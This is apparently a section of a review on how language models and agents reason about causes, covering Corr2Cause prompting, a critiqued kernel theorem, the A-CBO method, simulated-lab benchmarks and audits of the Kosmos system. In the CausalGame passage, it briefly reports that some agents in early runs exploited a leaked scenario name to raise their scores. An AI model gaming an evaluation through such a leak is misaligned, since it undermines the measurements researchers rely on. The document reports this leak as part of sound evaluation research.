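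In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested a sequence of four prompts on models trained to reason at length before answering. Small programs checked the output of each stage and passed it to the next. The baseline was a single prompt that named the algorithm's steps, which is harder to beat than a bare question. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 with the single prompt and 0.84 with the four. It found the links and colliders almost perfectly and did worst on the last stage, checking the claim. The four prompts used nearly three times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

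Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, have the model write the graph down before judging the claim. In the first turn, the model fills in a form with fields for the links, the separated pairs, the colliders and the arrows. In the second, it gets the form back and answers the question. No outside program solves any part of the problem. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, used a looser version of this idea, with the model building a general knowledge graph.

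In one five-variable item, the stated independences imply the links A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D, with colliders at C and E, each caused by both A and B. The claim to be judged is that A and C have a common effect. Since B causes C, and C is among the variables that separate B from D, C must cause D. A must also cause D, because an arrow from D to A would complete a loop through C. D is therefore a common effect of A and C, and the answer is yes.

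The open model Qwen3.5-27B, given instructions for the PC algorithm in a single prompt, wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning on this item. It mistook A for a collider on a path where the collider was E, dropped the link A–D and answered no. When it filled in the form first, it answered correctly. The steps that Sgouritsa and colleagues list include no rule against loops, so even a model that followed them perfectly would leave A–D without a direction and answer no.

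The table gives F1 on Corr2Cause. The single prompt for PaLM 2 had worked examples, and the others described the PC algorithm.

| Model | How the work was divided | Single prompt | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Eight questions | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Four prompts | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | Four prompts | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Graph first | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Graph first | 0.77 | 0.86 |
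| Gemma-4-31B | Graph first | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Graph first | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Dividing the work helps strong models less, because they already do well with one prompt. Renaming also no longer makes their scores collapse. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.83 on renamed items in a single run when it wrote the graph first.

An extra turn does not explain the gain. When Sun and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write its first-turn analysis as ordinary prose, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the single prompt in the same run, mainly because it wrongly answered yes more often. The model's answers also depend on the graph it gets back. In 192 cases, the researchers hid the original text and replaced the graph with a valid one that made the opposite answer correct, and the model changed its answer in 90%. When the original text was visible, it changed its answer in only 28%.

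Most of the remaining mistakes came from missing or faulty graphs. Among the graphs that passed a check for internal consistency, 98.4% implied the correct answer. Writing the graph first helped even more on larger problems. In pilot tests on random graphs with seven variables, it raised F1 from 0.28 with the single prompt to 0.92.

Models do much worse without instructions. When Sun and colleagues kept the form but replaced the description of the PC algorithm with a request for a causal analysis, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell to 0.36. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar score of 0.35 for the older Qwen3-32B in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*. They also trained the much smaller Qwen3-4B on 66,603 generated problems about probabilities, interventions and counterfactuals. Its score on Corr2Cause rose from 0.32 to 0.48, although the training set was not built from that benchmark.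 So recent models can carry out much of the deduction, but they often don't choose the right procedure, or perhaps don't recognise the conventions, unless the prompt explains them.

Anyone who only wants the answers can use a short program instead of a language model. The program runs the PC algorithm on the listed independences, checks the claim in every resulting graph, and is always right. An agent that can write code could do the same if it translates the text correctly.

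### A theorem about why models fail

Roy and Parbhoo argue that the failures are unavoidable for models trained in the usual ways. Their argument concerns kernel predictors. Such a predictor turns a text χ, here a question together with a proposed answer, into a fixed list of numbers φ(χ), called its features. It then scores the text by a weighted sum:

s(χ) = ⟨w, φ(χ)⟩

The kernel K(χ, χ′) is the inner product of two texts' features and measures how similar the texts are. Suppose that the weights w have length at most B and the features have length at most κ. Take one question with a right answer and a wrong answer, χ⁺ and χ⁻, whose similarity, scaled so that 1 is the maximum, is at least 1 − δ. The theorem states that

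s(χ⁺) − s(χ⁻) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

With B = 10 and κ = 1, two answers with a similarity of 0.98 can differ in score by at most 2. At a similarity of 0.9998, they can differ by at most 0.2. The weights would have to grow without bound to keep a fixed gap in score as δ shrinks towards zero.

The proof is short. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference in scores is at most B times the distance between the two lists of features. If the lists have lengths a and b, then

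distance² ≤ a² + b² − 2(1 − δ)ab = (a − b)² + 2δab

If a = b, this is at most 2δκ², and taking the square root gives the theorem.

Roy and Parbhoo do not require a = b, and the last step of their proof fails without it. Suppose that each text has one feature, equal to 1 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one. The scaled similarity is then 1, so δ is 0 and the theorem implies that the scores are equal. But with a weight of 1, the scores differ by 0.5. Requiring all the feature vectors to have the same norm repairs the theorem, and kernels are often scaled that way.

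To apply the result, they argue that the right and wrong answers become more alike as graphs grow. An item contains roughly d² statements for d variables, but the two answers differ only in a few words at the end, so δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d². Going from 6 to 24 variables would cut the largest possible gap to a quarter.

### Do trained language models behave like kernel predictors?

The theorem applies to a language model only if the model's features stay nearly fixed during training and only their weighting changes. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and it describes some very wide networks well. Roy and Parbhoo extend the theorem to fine-tuning, to training on preferred and rejected answers, and to learning from examples in a prompt, citing theoretical work and approximating the effect of a training step. They acknowledge that networks can leave the lazy regime and learn new features,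 in which case the limit no longer applies.

There is reason to doubt that the limit constrains real models, because the theorem is not specific to causes. It would apply equally to a model given a long contract and asked whether the tenant may keep a dog. The text ending in "yes" and the text ending in "no" are almost identical, and δ shrinks as the contract gets longer. If the argument showed that models cannot judge causal claims about large graphs, it would also show that they cannot answer yes-or-no questions about long documents, which they do all the time.

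The theorem limits how far apart the two scores can be, but not which is higher, so a model that always picks the higher-scoring answer can still be right when the gap is small. The two answers also don't have to be so similar when a model reasons first. In the five-variable item above, Qwen3.5-27B's successful and unsuccessful attempts differed throughout, not just in the last word.

The chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ are Markov equivalent, as the correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 showed earlier. Roy and Parbhoo's introductory example is therefore also mistaken. It notes that both graphs produce the same text, but says that they are not Markov equivalent and need opposite labels. Corr2Cause computes each label from the whole Markov equivalence class, so the same text and claim always get the same label. "V₁ directly causes V₂" is true in the chain and false in the fork, so its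 label is no.

### Simulated interventions

Roy and Parbhoo propose a remedy, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), in which the model answers small questions about interventions and a program chooses the graph.

1. The model reads the text and proposes candidate graphs, eight in their experiments. The program gives each the same probability.
2. For every pair of variables, the program works out which candidates predict that one would change if someone set the other. It picks the pair whose answer should narrow down the candidates the most.
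3. The model answers the question, for example "Does Z change if X is set?", three times, and the program takes the majority.
4. The program multiplies the probability of each candidate by 0.9 if it predicted that answer and by 0.1 if it did not, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until one graph has a probability above 0.99, or for at most 20 rounds.

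Suppose the candidates are the chain X → Y → Z, in which setting X changes Z, and the fork X ← Y → Z, in which it doesn't. If the model answers yes when asked whether setting X changes Z, the chain's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A second yes raises it to 0.988 and a third to 0.999, so the program stops and returns the chain.

They also offer a proof that the method finds the true graph within log n / log((1 − η)/η) rounds, rounded up, where n is the number of candidates and η is the model's error rate. The proof assumes that every question separates the true graph from all the others, which is generally impossible. With eight candidates and an error rate of 0.1, the formula gives one round, but a single yes or no can only divide eight graphs into two groups. The proof also guarantees only a 20% probability of success after that round. In their experiments, most models took 8 to 12 rounds.

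### What A-CBO scored

On Corr2Cause, Roy and Parbhoo report large gains for models that they did not train further.

| Model | F1, asked directly | F1, with A-CBO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

They conclude that model capability alone cannot solve the task and that the improvement comes entirely from the loop. But GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B both scored 0.85 when a single prompt explained the PC algorithm. The low figures for direct questions resemble those that others obtained without such instructions. A fairer baseline would include the procedure in the prompt and allow as many calls as A-CBO, which can query the model up to 60 times per item.

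The comparison with the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, which scored 0.92 in the original benchmark paper, is also uncertain, because Roy and Parbhoo say they used 7,524 test items but the test set has only 1,162. 7,524 is the number of five-variable items in the training set.

It is also unclear how the method scores so highly, because the algorithm as printed returns only one graph. In the four-variable item above, three of the eight graphs that fit the text would wrongly give the answer "yes". A method that picks one graph should therefore often accept claims that the text leaves open.

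They also built a larger benchmark with 7 to 24 variables and 18,000 test items. The correct answer to every item is no, so a program that rejected every claim without reading it would score 100%. GLM-5.1 with A-CBO reached an accuracy of 83% in one table and 86% in another. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large averaged 52%, falling to 35% on the largest graphs. At 83%, GLM-5.1 accepted about one false claim in six, and the test can't show whether it would have recognised a true one.

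The test set contains only false claims, which also complicates the result for RoBERTa. In the full new dataset, the share of true claims rises from 16% with seven variables to 46% with 18 or more. If the training items follow that pattern, a model trained on them may learn to answer yes more often as graphs grow, and every yes is an error on this test set. RoBERTa's fall to 35% may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between training and test items rather than the geometry of kernels.

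### Are the model's replies experimental results?

When a laboratory sets X and measures Z, the result depends on how the world works. In A-CBO, nobody sets any variable, and the model computes its reply from the text of the item, its training and some randomness in its output. The chain and the fork produce the same text, so the model is equally likely to say yes whichever is true.

If that likelihood is p, the model is right with probability p when the chain is true and 1 − p when the fork is true, so it can't be right more than half the time in both cases. If the two graphs start out equally probable, the correct Bayesian update after a yes leaves each at 0.5, however many times the program asks. A-CBO instead reaches 0.999 after three replies because it treats each reply as an independent measurement that is right 90% of the time.

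Roy and Parbhoo do state an assumption that would avoid this. They argue that if the model answers questions about interventions correctly more than half the time, its answers "carry the same logical content as a physical experiment". They also acknowledge that the true graph may not be distinguishable from the others in some equivalence classes. So their argument depends on when a model could meet the assumption.

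A language model could deduce causes from stated correlations when the text already determines the answer. In the item where A and B are independent and both correlate with C, setting A must change C, and a model that reasons well will say so. That reply is a deductive step that adds no information to the text, but it may still help the model reach the right conclusion.

It could also do so when the variables have real names and the training text includes reliable reports of interventions on them. The reply is then only as good as the literature, as the hormone therapy example showed. Corr2Cause prevents models from relying on such reports by using letters in place of real variable names.

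Otherwise, new data on the intervention's effect has to come from something outside the model, such as a laboratory or a simulator. The model could then report or interpret the result.

Roy and Parbhoo's model proposes all the candidates and supplies every answer that changes their probabilities, while a program only combines those answers. Roy and Parbhoo still describe the model as playing only the supporting role that Wu and colleagues recommend, because the program makes the final choice.

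### What the gains may show

A-CBO may still help for the same reason as the other methods in this section. The model writes down explicit graphs and considers one pair of variables at a time, while a program traces the paths through each graph without error. Judging a claim was o3-mini's worst stage, so giving that work to a program should help. Asking for eight candidate graphs also gives the model several chances to include a correct one.

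Roy and Parbhoo did not separate these effects. A useful test would let the model propose eight graphs and choose among them by a simple vote, or by checking each against the listed independences, without any questions about interventions. If that scored as well as the full loop, the simulated interventions would be unnecessary.

A better version for this task would let the model reply "the text does not determine this" and have the program keep every graph that fits, as the PC algorithm does.

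## Do agents find causes when they can run experiments?

The interventions in A-CBO took place only in the model's replies, so they could not add evidence. In 2026 several groups built simulated laboratories in which an agent requests experiments and a separate program computes the results from a structural causal model the agent cannot see.

An agent in these environments can't recall the answer from its training text, because a program generates the graph at random and the variable names are either invented or unreliable as clues to what causes what. Experiments also let the agent distinguish graphs that produce the same correlations, such as the chain and the fork, which it couldn't do from passive data alone. Because the researchers know the hidden model, they can calculate the result of any possible experiment, including those the agent never ran.

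### The crystal task

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, set agents a task about the resonance frequency of crystals. They published it in May 2026.

1. A program draws a causal graph with three to seven variables, such as temperature, radiation and frequency, and an equation for each.
2. The agent sees a few records of earlier measurements.
3. It changes one property at a time on a "manipulator" crystal and sees all the resulting measurements. With six variables, it can do this up to 20 times.
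4. At each step it writes down its current graph and its equation for the frequency.
5. It then sees every property of a second crystal except the frequency, which it must predict.

Unlike do(X = x), which removes the arrows into X, these interventions change only the constant in a property's equation, so a crystal's temperature still responds to its other causes.

On six-variable graphs, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but its F1 for the arrows was only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy on the frequency fell to 80% and its F1 for the arrows rose to 0.80.

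This gap is understandable because the agent can see all of the second crystal's other properties and needs only an equation that links them to the frequency. It can fit that equation without knowing whether radiation affects temperature or temperature affects radiation. But someone who wants to change the frequency by adding radiation needs to know this, because some of the effect may pass through temperature.

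Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of informative interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On four-variable graphs, the share of its predictions that were correct rose from 48% to 90%, but its F1 score for the graphs' arrows fell. It seems to have used the results mainly as extra records for fitting the frequency equation.

Many agents stopped too early, leaving about half of their interventions unused whether they succeeded or failed. But in the failed runs, the final equations often contradicted measurements the agent had already collected. When the researchers had the agent check its hypothesis against its own data before answering, accuracy on four-variable graphs rose from 48% to 60%. The 48% matches GPT-5-mini's usual score. If each percentage comes from 50 graphs, the gain is six correct answers, so some of it may be luck.

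### Repairing an organism without finding the fault

An agent can also change a system successfully and still be wrong about what caused the problem. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the company Relation Therapeutics, tested this on simulated organisms. Each had 20 genes with names such as G008, three external signals and three measurable traits. One hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, had pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range.

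The agent could run up to 31 experiments, raising, lowering or blocking genes and switching on signals. Before it could test a repair, it had to name the fault, and it could not change its answer afterwards.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus scored only 55% for naming the fault and Sonnet 35%. These scores give half credit for the right gene with the wrong type of fault. Across 60 organisms of varying difficulty, Opus 4.6 repaired 98% and, under strict marking, named the fault in 53%.

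Repairing a problem is easier than finding its cause because several interventions can work. Suppose that a faulty gene overactivates a second gene, which disturbs a trait. Turning down the second gene restores the trait, and an agent that tries this may conclude that the second gene was at fault. Turning down the second gene would not fix any other harm that the first gene causes.

The agents had often seen evidence against their diagnoses. In 43 organisms, another fault would have produced the same initial symptoms, but at least one available experiment could distinguish it from the real one. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of the relevant sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. They ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing the evidence, so they had time to use it. However, they did little to seek it out, since about 24% of their experiments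 could distinguish the competing faults, compared with 19% if they had chosen experiments at random.

### Where does the diagnosis break down?

Gogleva and colleagues replayed real investigations to seven models and gradually gave them less help. In the easiest test, a model saw two suspected faults, the result expected from each, and the actual result of one experiment. Six of the seven models chose the right fault every time, and the seventh did so 97% of the time. The models also usually revised a working hypothesis when such a result contradicted it.

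The harder tests used a full log, typically of 22 experiments. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 43 organisms, alongside each model's score in its own investigations.

| Model | Log, two suspects and their predictions | Log and two suspects | Log only | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
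| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

The models could find the decisive result in a long log. Their scores fell sharply when they had to work out for themselves what results each suspected fault would produce. With only two suspected faults to choose from, guessing would be right about half the time. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with working out the expected results.

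That conclusion needs some care because the predictions came from a program that knew the hidden network. The predictions therefore gave the models new information as well as saving them work, and the researchers do not show that anyone could have derived them from 22 experiments. Qwen 3.5's scores are also odd. It named the fault 77% of the time with no list of suspects, but only 53% of the time when choosing between two, which should be easier.

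Agents that had tested the faulty gene or signal in both directions, up and down, diagnosed the fault 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had tested it in only one direction. Comparing the two directions makes sense because a gene that is already stuck high should respond little to being pushed higher and much more to being blocked.

But this link is itself a correlation, as Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely both to test it thoroughly and to name it, so suspicion could be a confounder. Researchers could check for this by randomly choosing which genes each agent must test both ways. A simple program that blocked and boosted every gene scored only 10% on diagnosis, which suggests that testing both ways isn't enough, although the program's rule for interpreting the results may have been poor.

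### Designing a fair comparison

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, a second study from November 2026, Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the experiments themselves. They tested 13 models in 6,727 episodes. Each model had to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with random names and estimate each cause's strength. It had a limited budget for buying observations and experiments.

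The difficulty is in telling direct causes from indirect ones. In the chain X → Y → Z, changing X also changes Z, so an agent that changes only X may conclude that X causes Z directly. If the agent also holds Y fixed, changing X no longer changes Z. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment, and many agents never ran one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it was given the results of controlled experiments, and in nine when the experiments left the other variables free. A budget 125 times as large raised its success rate on linear problems from 17% to 78%, but mostly because the model tested more variables. Even with the larger budget, it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes.

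Limiting how much data the agent could buy at once raised its success rate from 21% to 64%, perhaps because it could no longer spend most of its budget on one experiment. Written instructions led three models to start running controlled experiments, and their success rates reached 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the instructions.

A short program found the exact causes in 98.7% of trials on five of the problems without interventions or a language model, by adjusting for other variables in observational data. Six language models together found them in 16 of 48 attempts on the same problems, with at least five times the budget. The program could do this because the sandbox has no hidden variables, which is rarely true of real data.

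### Do the two studies conflict?

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors in the linear problems to experimental design, whereas Gogleva and colleagues found agents that had the evidence but failed to use it. Much of this difference comes from how each group decides what caused an error.

Liu and colleagues attribute each error to the first step at which the agent fell short, and they count only experiments as evidence. An agent that gathered many observations but never analysed them therefore counts as having collected no evidence. To see how much this mattered, they ran the missing analysis themselves and gave the agent credit whenever that analysis produced the right answer.

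| What went wrong | Counting experiments only | Counting observations too |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never tested the variable | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Its tests did not isolate the direct effect | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| It collected too little data | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| It had the evidence but did not draw the right answer | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| It answered while the question was still open | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The share of errors due to design (the first three rows) falls from 94.0% to 31.3%. The starting figure differs slightly from 94.4% because some episodes had no stored observations. Liu and colleagues call this drop an upper bound on the change, since the agents never did the analysis they are credited with. But by this count, the most common failure is much like the one in the organisms.

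The tasks also differ. An agent studying an organism has enough experiments to test every gene, and the readings contain little noise. In the other sandbox, the agent has to decide how much data to buy and which variables to hold fixed. Yet both studies found that models usually interpret a comparison correctly when given one, but often fail to construct one themselves.

The 94.4% also mostly describes one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of the 3,091 errors that Liu and colleagues break down by model. In the nonlinear problems, without special instructions, Sonnet 4.6 typically ran no controlled experiments, while two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra, typically ran eight and nine, respectively.

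### Newer models and harder repairs

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tests some of the newest models on simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse whose output has dropped. The agent can run 15 experiments and adjust about 25 controls. The controls have realistic names, but a program assigns their causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little and may mislead. A fix counts if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. For full success, the agent must also give a largely correct account of the causes.

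GPT-6 Astra succeeded fully in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Their fixes worked more often, in about 53%, 44% and 37% of cases respectively, though the 37% figure comes from a larger set of test cases. So even these models sometimes repair a system without explaining it correctly.

The main obstacle here seems to have been finding a fix. According to Chen and colleagues, the strongest models tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination, and agents that tried a working fix almost always recommended it. When a system had two independent causes, GPT-6 Astra fixed 6% of cases and the other two models fixed 2% or fewer. Working out which causal question to ask was evidently much harder than answering one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% on a companion test in which the question named the causal relation or decision at issue, but it fully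 succeeded in fewer than 4% of the repairs.

Language models do not yet clearly beat older algorithms at recovering a whole causal graph by experiment either. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) combined the PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions. In their September 2026 test, this combination had an F1 score of 0.43, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.32, GPT-5.4 had 0.23, and a random graph had 0.24. The language models proposed too many arrows, while PC proposed too few. Deb and colleagues describe these results as a calibration of the benchmark, so the exact figures may change.

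### When the available records mislead

In the environments so far, the agent's records are mostly a fair sample. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 models on records that are misleading by design. The agent designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers then test on 1,000 drones. The records are misleading because the agent sees damage only on the drones that come back.

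In one scenario, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Suppose bad weather breaks half of the antennas, and 80% of drones with a broken antenna survive, compared with 40% of the others (these numbers are invented). Out of 100 drones, 40 return with a broken antenna and 20 with a working one. An agent that sees broken antennas on two thirds of the survivors may decide to strengthen the antenna, which would get more drones shot down. Survival is a collider here, and the agent sees only the drones that survived.

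A second group of scenarios has a hidden confounder. Electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and whether they fail, so altitude looks more important than it is.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Random designs reached 52%. When the researchers removed the selection bias by balancing the records, the models' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, so the missing drones explain part of the shortfall.

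Some of the rest may be sampling noise. In a batch of 20 drones, chance alone typically moves a 60% survival rate by about 11 percentage points. The researchers calculated the best designs from the hidden model. Their simple comparison strategies do not show what a good statistical method could achieve with the same 200 drones.

Three language models also judged the agents' written explanations and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. The judges agreed moderately on these scores, but the designs provide some independent evidence. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 tried a weakly protected antenna, saw 70% of its drones survive, and then submitted a design with a stronger one.

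In early runs, some agents got round the problem because the simulator's interface revealed the scenario's name, which could include the word "trap". Agents that repeated the name in their reports had survival rates 18.5 points higher, on average, than in later runs without it. The researchers fixed the leak before collecting their main results. A hidden causal model prevents recall only if nothing else in the environment reveals the answer.

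### Does experience help?

*CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, October 2026) describes teaching agents to develop causal understanding as people do. It adds a memory and some tools to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, but does not train the model, so the results cannot show whether training would help. The memory keeps causal explanations from earlier tasks, with the conditions under which each one held. A separate program lists combinations of hypotheses that fit the known constraints and suggests observations that could distinguish between them.

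The system had the highest average survival rate in each of three CausalGame scenarios. In the antenna scenario it reached 86.4%, compared with 73.4% for a version without the causal parts and 55.9% for a standard agent using the same model. In a scenario with noisy weather, the system reached 31.7% and the standard agent 30.4%.

Each figure is an average of only three runs, and for some of the alternatives the standard deviation across runs was about 15 points. The 86.4% is also slightly above the best rate CausalGame reports for its scenarios, so the two groups may have used different versions. The results are encouraging for this kind of support, but a larger test could easily change the size of the gain.

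### Right answers with wrong explanations

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, June 2026) shows how an agent can misread a result that looks good. In a simulated particle physics experiment, agents had to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reached a detector in ice.

Three of the five Claude Opus 4.6 agents with the most open-ended instructions measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper burst at the start.

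Their own data showed the opposite. Electron events contained about eight times as much light as muon events, so a few late arrivals stretched the total duration and pushed most of the light into the first quarter of that time. The share of light in the first nanosecond of arrival was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. At 25 metres, where the amounts of light were similar, the agents' measure no longer separated the particles, though it should have if the explanation were correct.

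Eulig found results that looked right but had wrong explanations in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in three of eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. All the runs used a single task, and he classified them himself. He says they show that the failure exists but not how common it is. When the instructions supplied the right measure, all five Opus agents used it correctly.

He proposes using the explanation to predict what will happen under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then testing that prediction. This check caught four of the seven cases, and recalculating the results with the correct measure caught the other three. However, he designed both checks after seeing the cases, and the second requires someone to already know the correct measure. The first is more useful for new science, and it resembles the step Yang and colleagues added for the crystals.

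### Letting a model choose only the experiment

A language model can also suggest which variable to change and leave the conclusions to an algorithm. *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents LeGIT, a method that does this with GPT-4o. The model reads descriptions of the variables and suggests some that are likely to influence many others. On most networks, its suggestions determine the first ten of 33 rounds of experiments. A numerical method then chooses the rest, and another algorithm builds the causal graph from the data.

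The table gives average structural Hamming distances. The human participants had postgraduate degrees or were studying for them, and saw the same information as the model.

| Network | Numerical method alone | Human choices | LeGIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Child | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Insurance | 16.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| Alarm | 19.6 | 22.6 | 17.4 |

LeGIT beat the numerical method on all four networks, though each result is an average of only five runs and some of the differences are small. With half as much experimental data, its lead grew on the three larger networks. The tests used familiar bnlearn networks with their real names, so GPT-4o may have recalled which variables matter most.

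Recall does less harm in this role than in most of the systems described earlier. If the model suggests a variable that affects nothing, the researcher wastes an experiment, but the suggestion does not itself add a false arrow to the causal graph.

### Confirmation in a real laboratory

All these experiments took place in simulators with causes specified in advance. A few language-model systems have also proposed causal hypotheses that people then tested in a laboratory. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, reported that its system, Robin, had proposed treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, by helping cells at the back of the eye take up and clear away debris. Human scientists tested candidate drugs on cultured cells and found that ripasudil, already used to treat glaucoma, increased this uptake.

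The result is good evidence that the drug increases the uptake of debris, because the scientists gave the drug to some cells and compared them with others. Whether greater uptake would preserve sight is a separate causal question, and answering it would take a clinical trial.

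## What goes wrong when agents draw causal conclusions from existing data, and how can it be caught?

Many of the causal claims that agents make are never tested in a laboratory, because the agents work only with existing data. Several of Robin's developers went on to build Kosmos, which does this on a large scale. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scientist gives the system a dataset and an open-ended goal, and it then works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, its agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. The system then writes three or four reports, with each statement linked to code or a publication.

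Experts checked 102 statements from three of these reports without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had used to support them. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the share varied by type of statement.

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

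Because there were only 19 interpretive statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Causal conclusions are usually interpretive statements, since they go beyond what a calculation or a single paper reports. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong and often treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

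An analysis of Alzheimer's disease shows how easily a causal interpretation can go beyond the data. Kosmos received protein measurements from small pools of neurons, which researchers had arranged along a scale that closely follows the build-up of the protein tau. It found that proteins from the material surrounding the cells declined faster beyond 0.58 on this scale, a little after the point, around 0.5, where neurons start to test positive for tau. Mitchener and colleagues write that this suggests the decline is "downstream of tau accumulation". But the researchers measured each pool only once, and the scale tracks tau rather than time, so the data do not establish that the decline came later. Even if it did, a common cause could have produced both changes. Five repeat runs by an agent supported the turning point, but they used the same data, so they tested the calculation rather than the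 causal interpretation.

### Genes as a natural experiment

Kosmos's most explicit causal claim is that high blood levels of SOD2, an antioxidant enzyme, may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. The claim comes from Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic variants as natural experiments. Children inherit variants from each parent largely at random, so people with a variant that raises SOD2 are a little like the treatment group in a trial. Confounders such as diet should not differ much between carriers and non-carriers.

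To estimate the protein's effect, researchers divide the variant's effect on the outcome by its effect on the protein. Suppose that carriers have 0.5 units more of the protein and 0.1 units less scarring. If the whole difference comes through the protein, each unit of protein reduces scarring by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 units. This calculation needs three assumptions:

1. The variant really does change the level of the protein.
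2. The variant and the outcome have no common cause. Ancestry can violate this, for example if a variant is more common in a population that also eats differently.
3. The variant affects the outcome only through the protein.

The third is the hardest to check. In the example, the variant might also alter a neighbouring gene that accounts for half of the difference in scarring. The protein's true effect would then be 0.1 per unit, but the method would still give 0.2. If the neighbouring gene accounted for the whole difference, a drug that raised the protein would not affect scarring.

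Kosmos estimated an effect of −0.231, and human researchers who analysed the same data got −0.258. Each analysis picked out 32 proteins, 31 of which were the same. So Kosmos carried out the procedure competently, although its instructions had named the software packages to use. The agreement is not evidence that the third assumption holds, because both analyses relied on it.

People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the variant that alters SOD2 and the one that alters scarring could be different. Researchers test for this with colocalisation. Kosmos's attempt failed for technical reasons, including many p-values stored as zero. Instead of fixing it, Kosmos used a related method, which pointed with near certainty to a single shared variant. The human analysis also supported a shared variant.

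A shared variant does not establish that SOD2 affects scarring, because it fits both the chain variant → SOD2 → scarring and the fork SOD2 ← variant → scarring. Kosmos also proposed a mechanism in which the variant disrupts a binding site for a small RNA molecule. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that current databases predict no such site at that position, and say that laboratory experiments to test the mechanism are under way.

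### An audit with random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three claims Kosmos made about radiation biology. For each, they measured how well the genes Kosmos chose predicted the outcome, then repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene groups. If random genes predict the outcome just as well, the chosen ones have no special connection to it.

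| Kosmos's claim | Result with Kosmos's genes | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict a cell's response through the p53 gene | Correlation −0.40, four cell lines | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts how strongly radiation switches certain genes off | Correlation 0.23, 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
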